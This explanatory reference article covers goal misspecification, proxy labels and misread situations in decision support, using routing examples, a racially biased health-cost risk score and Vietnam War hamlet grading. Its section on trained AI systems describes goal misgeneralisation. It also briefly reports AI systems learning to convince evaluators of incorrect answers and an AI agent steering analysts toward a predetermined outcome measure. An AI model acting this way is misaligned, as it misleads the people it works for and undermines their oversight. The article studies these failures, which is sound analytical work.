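# Wrong goals and misread situations in decision support systems

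## What a decision support system pursues, and how it can go wrong

A decision support system is software that ranks, scores, warns or recommends, while a person formally takes the decision. Dispatchers use such software to choose routes for ambulances, hospitals use it to pick out patients at risk, and courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Military uses run, in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from whom or what to attack to whom to detain and for how long. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, which commissioned the study from Arthur Holland Michel and published its own observations with it.)

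Older systems follow rules that people wrote, and the same input always produces the same output. Newer ones often use machine learning, where a program works out its own rules from examples. Such a program might classify an object as a missile because it resembles things labeled "missile" in the training data. The ICRC points out that both types rest on assumptions about what a measurable attribute means. With machine learning, people may never have written those assumptions down.

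In American medicine, whether decision support software is legally a medical device depends partly on the clinician's role in the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that a 2016 law excludes certain decision support software from the definition of a medical device. A summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), gives one condition for this exclusion. The software must be intended to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

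A person with formal authority over a decision may have little control over it in practice. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other available evidence. The ICRC also warns that the user may become a "rubber stamp", because a complex system may combine several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into one output that the user can only approve or reject. The decision therefore depends heavily on the system's advice.

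A decision support system can give bad advice for two broad reasons. It may pursue a goal other than the one its users want, or it may pursue the right goal based on an inaccurate picture of the situation. These failures look much the same from outside but need different repairs, so investigators who confuse them will change a part of the system that was working.

### Why the advice rests on proxies

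Every decision support system has an objective, a quantity that its builders set it to maximise or minimise. A route finder might minimise travel time. A risk model minimises the gap between its predictions and recorded outcomes. The objective is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

Decision-makers think about things nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care or an applicant's future performance at work. A predictive model cannot train on these, so it learns to reproduce a recorded outcome, called a label. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the outcome people have in mind and Y for the label that replaces it. Their examples of Y* and Y are recidivism and re-arrest, creditworthiness and loan default, job performance and a supervisor's review, and medical need and the cost of care. In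 each case, an organisation already holds records of Y, usually because it collected them for another purpose.

Y can differ from Y* in more than one way. The simplest is that the record measures something else. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses re-arrest as an example. Research has found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that differ little in prevalence by race, so a model that predicts re-arrest accurately may predict actual crime badly. More arrest data would not help, because it would still record arrests rather than crimes.

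Missing outcomes cause a different problem. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned away would have. Decisions also change the outcomes that later serve as labels. Guerdan and colleagues mention a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving the patient's health. If medical costs are the label for poor health, the label rises as the patient gets better.

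Not every proxy is bad. Several American child welfare agencies have to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The models discussed in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) estimate the chance that a child will end up in foster care, as a proxy for risk.

Coston and colleagues report a check on one such proxy. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the home-removal score of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool also identified children with a heightened risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay for injury, and concluded that foster placement was a reasonable proxy for harm. This is evidence for the proxy in the setting where they tested it, but it doesn't show what would happen to the score if the agency changed its policy on removing children.

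### A model of good and bad advice

U(a, c) is the value to the user of taking action a in situation c. The software has no direct access to c, so it works from c′, a picture of the situation based on sensors, records and typed entries. It recommends the action with the highest proxy score, P(a, c′). If the objective is to minimise a quantity, such as minutes, P is the negative of that quantity.

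A decision support system usually has a less complete picture of the situation than its user. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the data a model receives from the context only the person has. For example, a physician may have a test result that just came in, and a social worker may have heard something over the phone.

The design situation is the range of conditions for which developers built, trained and tested the system. An objective is sound in that range if the action with the highest P is also the best, or nearly the best, on U. The values of P and U need not match. For example, a system meant to find the fastest road can rank roads by length if the shortest road is always the fastest.

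The recommendation can then come loose from U at three points:

- P departs from U in the design situation itself. This is a wrong goal, or goal misspecification: an objective that gives bad advice even under the conditions its builders had in mind.
- P matches U in the design situation and stops matching it in the present one. This is a proxy outside its range.
- P is sound in the present situation too, but c′ is not c, and the error changes which action comes out on top. This is a misread situation: the system pursues a sound objective on a false picture of the facts.

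A little arithmetic keeps the faults apart when they occur together. Let b be the action that is best for the user in the true situation, p the action that the proxy would put on top given a true picture, and r the action that the system in fact recommends. The user's loss splits into two parts:

U(b, c) − U(r, c) = [U(b, c) − U(p, c)] + [U(p, c) − U(r, c)]

The first bracket is the loss due to the system's objective, and it is never negative because b is by definition the best available option. The second is the loss due to misreading the situation. It can be negative, because a mistake about the facts will sometimes lead a system with a bad objective to choose a good action.

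The model also explains why a proxy outside its range is hard to catch in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts training environments by whether they distinguish a proxy from the true goal. In a non-distinguishing environment, every way of acting that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never gives a signal against pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing environment, some ways of acting serve the proxy but work against the true goal. If the whole design situation is non-distinguishing, no amount of testing inside it will reveal the problem.

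Systems often end up outside the situation they were designed for because of a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use. The population may change, or people may adjust their behaviour in response to the score. Coston and colleagues list both as threats to reliability. In war the shift may be deliberate, and the ICRC expects adversaries to behave in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete. A shift may make the proxy a poor stand-in for the goal, corrupt the system's picture of the situation, or do no damage. A system can also misread a situation without any shift, for example because someone forgot to enter some data.

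Searching for a high score can push a proxy outside the range where it tracks the goal, even if the world does not change. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, two of which bear directly on the model. In the "regressional" kind, the proxy correlates only imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the "extremal" kind, optimisation reaches cases so unusual that the old correlation no longer applies. This is much more likely in a tool that searches through millions of possible schedules than in one that compares two roads.

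### An ambulance and a bridge

Suppose a dispatcher must send an ambulance to a patient by one of two roads. The hill road takes 9 minutes. The other road crosses a bridge. The dispatcher cares only about how soon the ambulance arrives, so U is minus the number of minutes the trip takes. The software recommends the bridge road, the dispatcher agrees, and the ambulance arrives late. Three different tools could have produced that advice.

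The fuel tool minimises fuel use. In its town the bridge road is flat and slow, and always takes 12 minutes, compared with 9 for the alternative. Nothing unusual happened on the day in question. The tool recommended the bridge road, as it does every day, and each time this delays the patient by 3 minutes.

The distance tool minimises distance. The bridge road is the shorter one and normally takes 6 minutes, and for years the shorter road was also the faster one, so the advice was right. Then a flood made the bridge road take 25 minutes. Because the flood did not change the road's length, the tool would have ranked it first even with a full report of the flood, adding 16 minutes to the trip.

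The time tool minimises time, which is what the dispatcher wants. The bridge road again takes 6 minutes on a normal day and 25 in the flood, but nobody has entered the flood report, so the tool compares 6 minutes with 9 for the other route and chooses the bridge. The trip again takes 16 minutes longer than necessary, but this time the whole delay falls in the second bracket of the formula, instead of the first as with the distance tool.

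The tools need very different repairs. A better flood sensor would have fixed the time tool's mistake but wouldn't have helped the other two. The fuel tool even shows that false information can help. If someone had wrongly reported the bridge closed, the tool would have sent the ambulance over the hill and saved 3 minutes.

### Two diagnostic questions

Two questions separate the three tools. They are a device for comparing cases, devised for this reference, and not an established test.

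1. Would perfect pursuit of the objective have done harm in the design situation?
2. Would the same objective have given good advice on a true picture of the present one?

| Tool | Harm in the design situation? | Good advice on a true picture? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Yes | No | Wrong goal |
| Distance | No | No | Proxy outside its range |
| Time | No | Yes | Misread situation |

The remaining combination, yes to both questions, is also possible. Here the system has a bad objective that would have worked in this case if it had had the facts right. Both the objective and the factual error need fixing, but only the factual error caused this failure.

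The questions need different evidence. To answer the question about design, an investigator needs the record of ordinary days, when the system worked as intended. To answer the question about the true picture, the investigator corrects the inputs and runs the system again. An investigator can actually do this with a rule-based tool, since the same input always gives the same output. If the system was partly an organisation of people following a target, the investigator has to work out on paper what it would have done with the correct inputs.

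It can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a proxy used outside its range, because the distinction depends on which situations the system was designed to handle. If the town floods every spring, the builders should have tested for floods, and one could fairly call distance a wrong goal from the start. If the flood was the first in a century, that criticism seems harsh. Documents about what the builders tested sometimes settle the matter, but often they do not, and the classification then depends on a judgement about what the builders should have foreseen.

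### When training leaves a different goal

The software described so far pursues its stated objective exactly, but a trained system may learn to pursue a different goal even when the reward used in training was correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it shows only when conditions differ from those in training.

A fourth, hypothetical tool is a router that learned from years of ambulance runs. Its builders correctly rewarded short journey times, but the bridge road was the fastest on every run, so the router's behaviour could be described equally well as taking the fastest road or as taking the bridge. On the day of the flood, the dispatcher enters the report correctly, and the router still sends the ambulance over the bridge.

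In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) name two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. They think most real problems meet both conditions. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the system's behaviour, one in which it acts to maximise some reward and one in which it follows a fixed procedure with no reward behind it. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and the reward-maximising explanation makes its behaviour more probable than the fixed-procedure explanation does.

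Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, which they test by asking whether a little tuning would get it to perform well. If it is not capable, the failure is one of competence. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, and their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

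The diagnostic questions do not distinguish the learned router from the time tool. In both cases, minimising time did no harm in the design situation, and minimising time on a true picture would have chosen the hill road. The inputs do distinguish them, because the flood report reached the learned router but not the time tool. But a report can reach a trained network and have no influence on its output, and then it is unclear whether the network misread the flood or pursued the wrong goal. Researchers dispute how far the distinction holds in such cases. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that failures of capability and of goal are difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, the training from labelled examples that lies behind most risk scores.

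### How other authors use the terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation as two ways a model can acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Its glossary defines misspecification as a failure in which the specified objective "serves as an imperfect proxy for the developer's intended goal". The report gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Misgeneralisation is a training failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data. For example, a game-playing agent ignored a coin after researchers moved it.

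Those definitions concern general-purpose AI, and their categories differ slightly from those in the model above. The report's misspecification covers both the fuel tool and the distance tool, because an "imperfect proxy" may be imperfect every day or only in a flood. The report has no exact term for the time tool. The nearest is "out-of-distribution failure", a failure on inputs, environments or tasks that training did not include, but a missing flood report need not involve any of these.

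Elsewhere the usage is looser. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the robot drives into it. The paper calls this a misspecified reward, although the reward worked well in every place the designer had considered, which makes it a proxy used outside its range. In the first version of the example, the robot also misreads the situation, because its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading when it meets lava. Some of the experiments remove this second fault by giving the robot a working lava indicator. A robot that takes the reward literally still drives through the lava, because the reward attaches no penalty to it.

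*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) summarises a finer division by Pan and colleagues. They distinguish proxies that weigh the right properties wrongly, proxies that use different properties to capture the same concept, and proxies that measure the right properties over too narrow a domain. They class all three as misspecification, though the third comes close to a proxy outside its range.

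Many writers on AI safety speak instead of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether the stated objective captures what people intend, and inner alignment is whether the trained system matches that objective. Writers differ on what inner alignment covers. Fourie uses the term for the goal a system has learned. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, report a broader use, in which inner misalignment is any gap between the best possible solution to the objective and the model that training produces. Under that definition, a model that simply makes mistakes is misaligned too, and they argue that some gap is practically certain, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops short of the optimum. The question about the design situation is therefore framed around perfect pursuit of the objective, to test the objective separately from the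 system's ordinary errors.

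## Health-care cost used as a measure of health need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex needs. Dedicated nurses coordinate these patients' care, and clinics reserve extra appointments for them. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies it as ImpactPro, sold by Optum.

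Nobody can directly observe how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and developers build software to predict need. This tool uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its label is therefore cost, which is used as a measure of need.

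At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, every patient received a score during the programme's enrolment period. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw more information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help.

### The gap at equal scores

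The sample came from the primary care patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and gave no other race or ethnicity. All were insured. The researchers had the tool's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access for commercial software.

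Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients. For HbA1c, a measure of long-run blood sugar, the gap was 0.6 percentage points. By an estimate based on earlier diabetes research, a gap of that size implies a 30% difference in mortality.

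Obermeyer and colleagues simulated enrolment without the gap by replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% of those above it. This increase measures how far the score was from treating equally sick patients equally. It does not predict what a retrained tool would do, and the retrained models described below changed the share much less.

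### Why an accurate cost forecast understates need

The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong.

Cost understated Black patients' health needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. With the number of chronic illnesses held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average, or $1,144 less with the specific illnesses held constant. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis. Without these adjustments, Black patients in the sample cost about 12% more than white patients, but they had 58% more active illnesses.

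Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other barriers, such as poor transport, jobs and child care that conflict with appointments, and lower trust in the health system among Black patients. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much each barrier contributes to the difference.

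Suppose two patients compete for one place in the programme. Patient A has five chronic conditions, and the health system will spend $1,500 on each of them next year, or $7,500 in total. Patient B has four chronic conditions and better access to care, so the system will spend $2,000 on each, or $8,000 in total. A perfect cost forecast would rank B first, although A is sicker.

A less accurate cost forecast would do better here. If each forecast had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1,000, A would rank first about 36% of the time. More training data would shrink the error and push that figure towards zero. A perfect forecast of the number of conditions would choose A every time, because A has five and the other patient has four.

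More data or greater accuracy would therefore not have solved the problem. The setting had not changed either, because the tool was scoring ordinary patients for the programme it was sold to support. The answer to the first diagnostic question is yes and the answer to the second is no, so this is a case of a wrong goal.

### What happened with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models all excluded race and differed only in their labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. They trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

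| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did reasonably well even on outcomes it was not trained to predict, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer comparing the models only on accuracy could easily have treated the choice of label as a minor detail.

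Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected for bias in the score. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two figures (P = 0.83). Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. The study concludes that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but even this may overstate their effect. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement.

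The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

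This is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap. It is weaker evidence that the new score measured need well, because the new label included a prediction of health and the test counted chronic conditions. A check against blood pressure or laboratory results would have been more independent.

### Whether cost was a legitimate target

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. The choice was also standard. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

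For some purposes, cost is the right thing to predict. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) gives the examples of setting insurance prices and reserves, but argues that predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion for choosing who would benefit from more care. Whether the model's objective is wrong therefore depends on its use, and the same model could give sound advice to an insurer's pricing department but mislead a clinic deciding which patients to offer more care.

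In a sales document quoted by Wang and colleagues, Optum offers to find people "in need of specialized intervention programs" and promises both clinical and financial returns. Even a buyer who wanted only the financial returns would have had a reason to avoid a model that predicts total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is closer to what such a buyer wants, and the model trained on it put about 50% more Black patients in the top group than the total-cost model did.

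Another defence of cost is that every alternative is also biased. A count of the conditions in a patient's record includes only diagnosed conditions, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that substandard care leads to underdiagnosis. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the count still understates their need, and the true gap is larger than the measured gap of 4.8 to 3.8.

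Doctors decide whom to test, so laboratory records, like a bank's loan records, are missing some outcomes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that predict acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, describes how these gaps can distort estimates of a model's accuracy.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show how much people would benefit from treatment. Wang and colleagues point out that treating people who are already at high risk may do less good than treating them earlier. This limitation also applies to the models trained on chronic conditions.

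These objections show that no label is neutral, but some are worse than others. The experiments measured the difference, and total cost did worst for a programme meant to manage chronic illness.

### How common the mismatch is

Wang and colleagues examined predictive optimization, their term for an organisation using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible applications, and chose eight for close study. They call the outcome people have in mind the "construct" and the label used to represent it the "target".

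They found a mismatch between construct and target in all eight. For ImpactPro, the COMPAS pretrial risk score and the Allegheny child welfare tool, earlier research had shown the mismatch in the application itself. For the other five, the evidence came from closely related applications or from their own analysis. HireVue, which sells hiring software, measures job performance by one-year retention for flight attendants and by average client ratings for tutors. Upstart, a lending platform, does not disclose its target. If it predicts repayment by a cut-off date, a borrower who pays a day late gets the same label as one who never pays.

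The authors chose eight applications that were consequential, widespread and well documented, so finding a mismatch in all eight does not give a rate for all such software. They also think some mismatch is unavoidable whenever the construct cannot be observed. A mismatch alone is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a tool does, and each case needs a comparison like the one between cost and chronic illness.

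The two groups of researchers disagree about what to do. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label biases by investing in better labels. Wang and colleagues list the mismatch among the flaws that design changes can't easily remove, and argue that such tools should count as illegitimate until their developers justify them. The experiment with the manufacturer gives the first view limited support, but it began only after outside researchers obtained data that most critics never see, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers.

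### Choosing and checking a label since 2025

Later audits confirm that the choice of label matters and show that it can lead to bias by sex as well as race. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two simple models that use the original study's features and differ only in their label. Training on health instead of cost reduced the racial gap in prediction error by 0.47 conditions. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that the health model did not have and that a check for racial bias alone would have missed.

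Auditing whether a model tracks health need requires a measure of need, and a poorly chosen measure can hide the model's fault. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing health-care software before deployment, requires a measure that is independent of the training label, that a clinician could defend, and that comes from outside the model's data pipeline. Cost would not meet these requirements for a model trained to predict cost. If the audit's result changes with the measure used, the framework calls for a better measure before drawing a conclusion.

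Developers can also compare labels before building a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for this, AEquity, and applies it to total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three. AEquity can only rank the labels it is given, so someone still has to propose a good one.

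Language models may increasingly be used to choose what a risk tool predicts. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in health care, child welfare and employment. They tested whether the code accounted for the effect of past decisions on recorded outcomes, since patients who received extra care may look healthy because the care worked. The correct target was the outcome a person would have without the intervention.

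Without guidance, none of the six models tested in August 2026 correctly handled the use of cost as a measure of need in the health-care task, and five newer models did so in only 2% of their responses. In 40% of responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not address it in the code. When the prompt described the intervention and the intended use, the newer models almost always handled the problem correctly.

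Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would choose cost as a label for need, but they cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. An analyst who lets such an agent choose the label may therefore not notice a bad choice.

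## Hamlet scores and body counts in the Vietnam War

The United States fought in South Vietnam to create a stable non-communist state that could survive without massive American help. Its opponents were the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency in the South, and the army of communist North Vietnam. About 200,000 American troops went in 1965, and more than half a million were there in 1969. The US withdrew in January 1973. Nobody could directly observe progress towards a stable state, so officials tracked things they could count.

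Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, encouraged this. He had applied mathematical analysis to management at Ford and filled his department with analysts from RAND, a research organisation. Under him, the department launched many data systems to track the war, with mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed one of these systems from archived tapes and documents.

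### How a hamlet got its grade

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in 1967 as a joint American and South Vietnamese effort to rate security in the countryside. The CIA based the first version on a scoring matrix that the Marine Corps already used. American district advisers used their own judgement to give each hamlet a letter from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the ratings did not always match actual conditions, and the US hired a defense consulting firm to design a more objective method.

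From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some every month and others every quarter. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province heads and drew on visits to hamlets and interviews with residents. The records leave out hamlets under Viet Cong control, about 3% of the monthly total.

A computer program turned the answers into a grade:

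1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started by treating the five grades as equally likely.
2. It updated those probabilities with Bayes's rule, using tables of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade.
3. It gave 5 points to an A, 4 to a B and so on down to 1 for an E, worked out the expected number of points, and rounded to the nearest whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade remained. To combine two scores, it took their average and rounded down.

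Suppose a group contained only one question, whether armed Viet Cong had entered the hamlet that month, and the answer was no. Let the probability of a "no" be 90% in an A hamlet, 80% in a B, 50% in a C, 20% in a D and 10% in an E. These percentages add up to 250, so if all five grades were equally likely beforehand, the hamlet is an A with probability 90/250, or 36%. The other grades get 32%, 20%, 8% and 4%. With grades scored from 5 for an A down to 1 for an E, the expected score is 3.88, which rounds to 4, a B.

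The arithmetic was more exact than its inputs. The developers surveyed field officers to get the probabilities for one of the groups, and the answers varied widely. They dropped the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. Rounding then lost information, since a group score of 4.4999 became a 4 and 4.5001 became a 5. Even so, Dell and Querubin report that large changes in the score went with real changes in security.

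Military planners received only the overall grade for each hamlet. From 1970 they considered it when allocating air strikes, along with regional goals, the position of friendly troops and enemy movements. More than half of air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders planned most attacks in advance under a quota. Before 1968 a planner had to answer a detailed set of questions before allocating a flight, but the military shortened it as the air war grew. A one-letter grade would have been convenient for planners working this way.

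### The body count

In February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk met General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, in Honolulu and gave him goals for the year. These included bringing more of the population into secure areas and wearing down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. According to *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the Army measured its progress, Westmoreland treated these two goals as sequential, with attrition first.

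The number of enemy dead was an obvious measure of attrition, and it had worked before. Daddis describes the Allied campaign in Normandy in 1944, when commanders could track their progress by the ground they held, the units they had ashore and the number of Germans they had killed or captured. Taking territory and killing the enemy both led to victory. Vietnam had no clear front lines, and holding ground no longer meant much, but units could still count bodies.

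Attrition would shrink the Viet Cong only if deaths and defections together exceeded new recruits, a condition that officials called the crossover point. The body count left out defections and recruits. Suppose troops in one district report 100 enemy dead, of whom 60 were fighters and 40 were civilians. If 70 of the civilians' relatives and neighbours join the insurgency because of the killings, the insurgency has 10 more fighters than before, but the reported body count is still 100.

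A fall in enemy activity was also hard to interpret. Insurgents might stop fighting because of their losses or because they were waiting for a better moment, according to a HistoryNet review of Daddis's book.

Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, looked good by the usual measures. American forces searched for a Viet Cong division northwest of Saigon, and the operation grew to 21 infantry battalions, more than 1,600 air sorties and 12,000 tons of bombs. On 6 November they inflicted 170 casualties, with one American killed and 23 wounded. Daddis argues that the Americans were so preoccupied with finding and destroying enemy units that they overlooked the political organisation in the villages, from which the Viet Cong drew much of their power. Crane (2012), reviewing Daddis's book in the *Journal of American History*, describes an assessment system that "mistook effort for progress".

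### How reporting changed the numbers

Goodhart's law also covers cases where people with goals of their own manipulate a measure, which *Embedded Agency* calls the "adversarial" kind. Parts of the armed forces treated the body count as an important sign of success, and a unit could raise it by exaggerating or by killing noncombatants and counting them as enemies.

Exaggerated body counts give headquarters a false picture of the facts, which an auditor would expose by counting the bodies. But if the troops had killed civilians and counted them as enemy dead, the auditor would find every body and might confirm the figure. Better record-keeping would therefore fix only part of the problem.

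In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules of engagement. He found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation, which is a judgement about incentives, not an estimate of how many people died because of them. The evidence from Colombia is firmer. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that similar incentives there led to civilian deaths.

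The hamlet scores had a related weakness, because the advisers who answered the questions belonged to the organisation advising the South Vietnamese government. David Donovan, who served in Vietnam and watched the data collection, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers hurried the job or passed it to subordinates. He also claimed that they inflated the answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, and note that scores tended to get worse between 1970 and 1972. That decline is only weak evidence against inflation, since conditions could have deteriorated faster than the scores did.

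The system had some protection against manipulation. The probability tables were secret, so an adviser could not work out which answer would move a hamlet into the next grade, and Dell and Querubin found no pile-up of hamlets just above the cut-offs. But an adviser who wanted to make a district look better could tell without the tables that reporting fewer attacks would help.

### Nearly identical hamlets and different amounts of bombing

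Planners chose targets where they thought the insurgency was strong or growing, so more Viet Cong activity in bombed hamlets might be a cause of the bombing rather than a result. A simple comparison of places the Air Force bombed with places it didn't therefore cannot show what the bombing did.

Dell and Querubin used the rounding rule to avoid this problem. They recalculated the unrounded scores, which nobody had printed or saved, and compared hamlets just below a cut-off between two grades with hamlets just above it. These hamlets were nearly the same in other respects, but the ones below had a worse grade. The main sample had about 12,200 hamlets, each included once, in the first quarter its score came close to a cut-off.

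Lower grades led to more bombing. On average, air or artillery fire hit near a village's populated areas in 28% of months. A score just below a cut-off raised that share by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, and by 4.4 points over the period until the Americans left. Hamlets just above and just below the cut-offs had previously received similar amounts of bombing. In 1969, when the computer produced scores but nobody sent them to planners, being below a cut-off made no difference to later bombing.

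The table gives the estimated effect of going from no bombing to the average amount, which was strikes in 26% of months.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Active guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
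| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads matter most for the argument because their members were local, so an increase in squads suggests new recruitment and not just fighters moving in from elsewhere. Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into the cities, where the government could control them more easily, but the study found no significant effect on population growth.

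A hamlet that became less secure after being bombed got a worse score the next quarter, which made further bombing more likely.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The estimates in the table establish the direction of the effect much better than its size, partly because they involve a large extrapolation. Being below a cut-off raised bombing by 4.4 points, about a sixth of the difference between no bombing and the average. The estimate for guerrilla squads implies that hamlets just below a cut-off were only about 4.5 points more likely to have a squad. Scaling that up to the full difference gives 27 points, assuming that each extra month of bombing does the same amount of harm. With the reported standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 49 points. The estimates for attacks and civic groups are not significant at the 5% level.

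Another possible problem is that the bombing record and most of the outcomes come from the same questionnaires that produced the scores. Advisers might have reported more Viet Cong activity to justify strikes, or less to show that strikes were working. Dell and Querubin therefore checked other sources. Military records show that American troops later operated more often near the more heavily bombed hamlets. In public opinion surveys, people in hamlets just below a cut-off reported more Viet Cong terrorism. South Vietnamese officials kept filling in the questionnaires for a year after the Americans left, and the estimated effects on security in that year were similar.

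The comparison is valid only if the grade affected hamlets through bombing alone. The study found that the grade had no immediate effect on ground troops, naval attacks, local defence forces or development teams. The cut-off between C and D provided another check, because planners bombed hamlets on both sides of it about equally, in around 50% of months. The study found no matching drop in security there.

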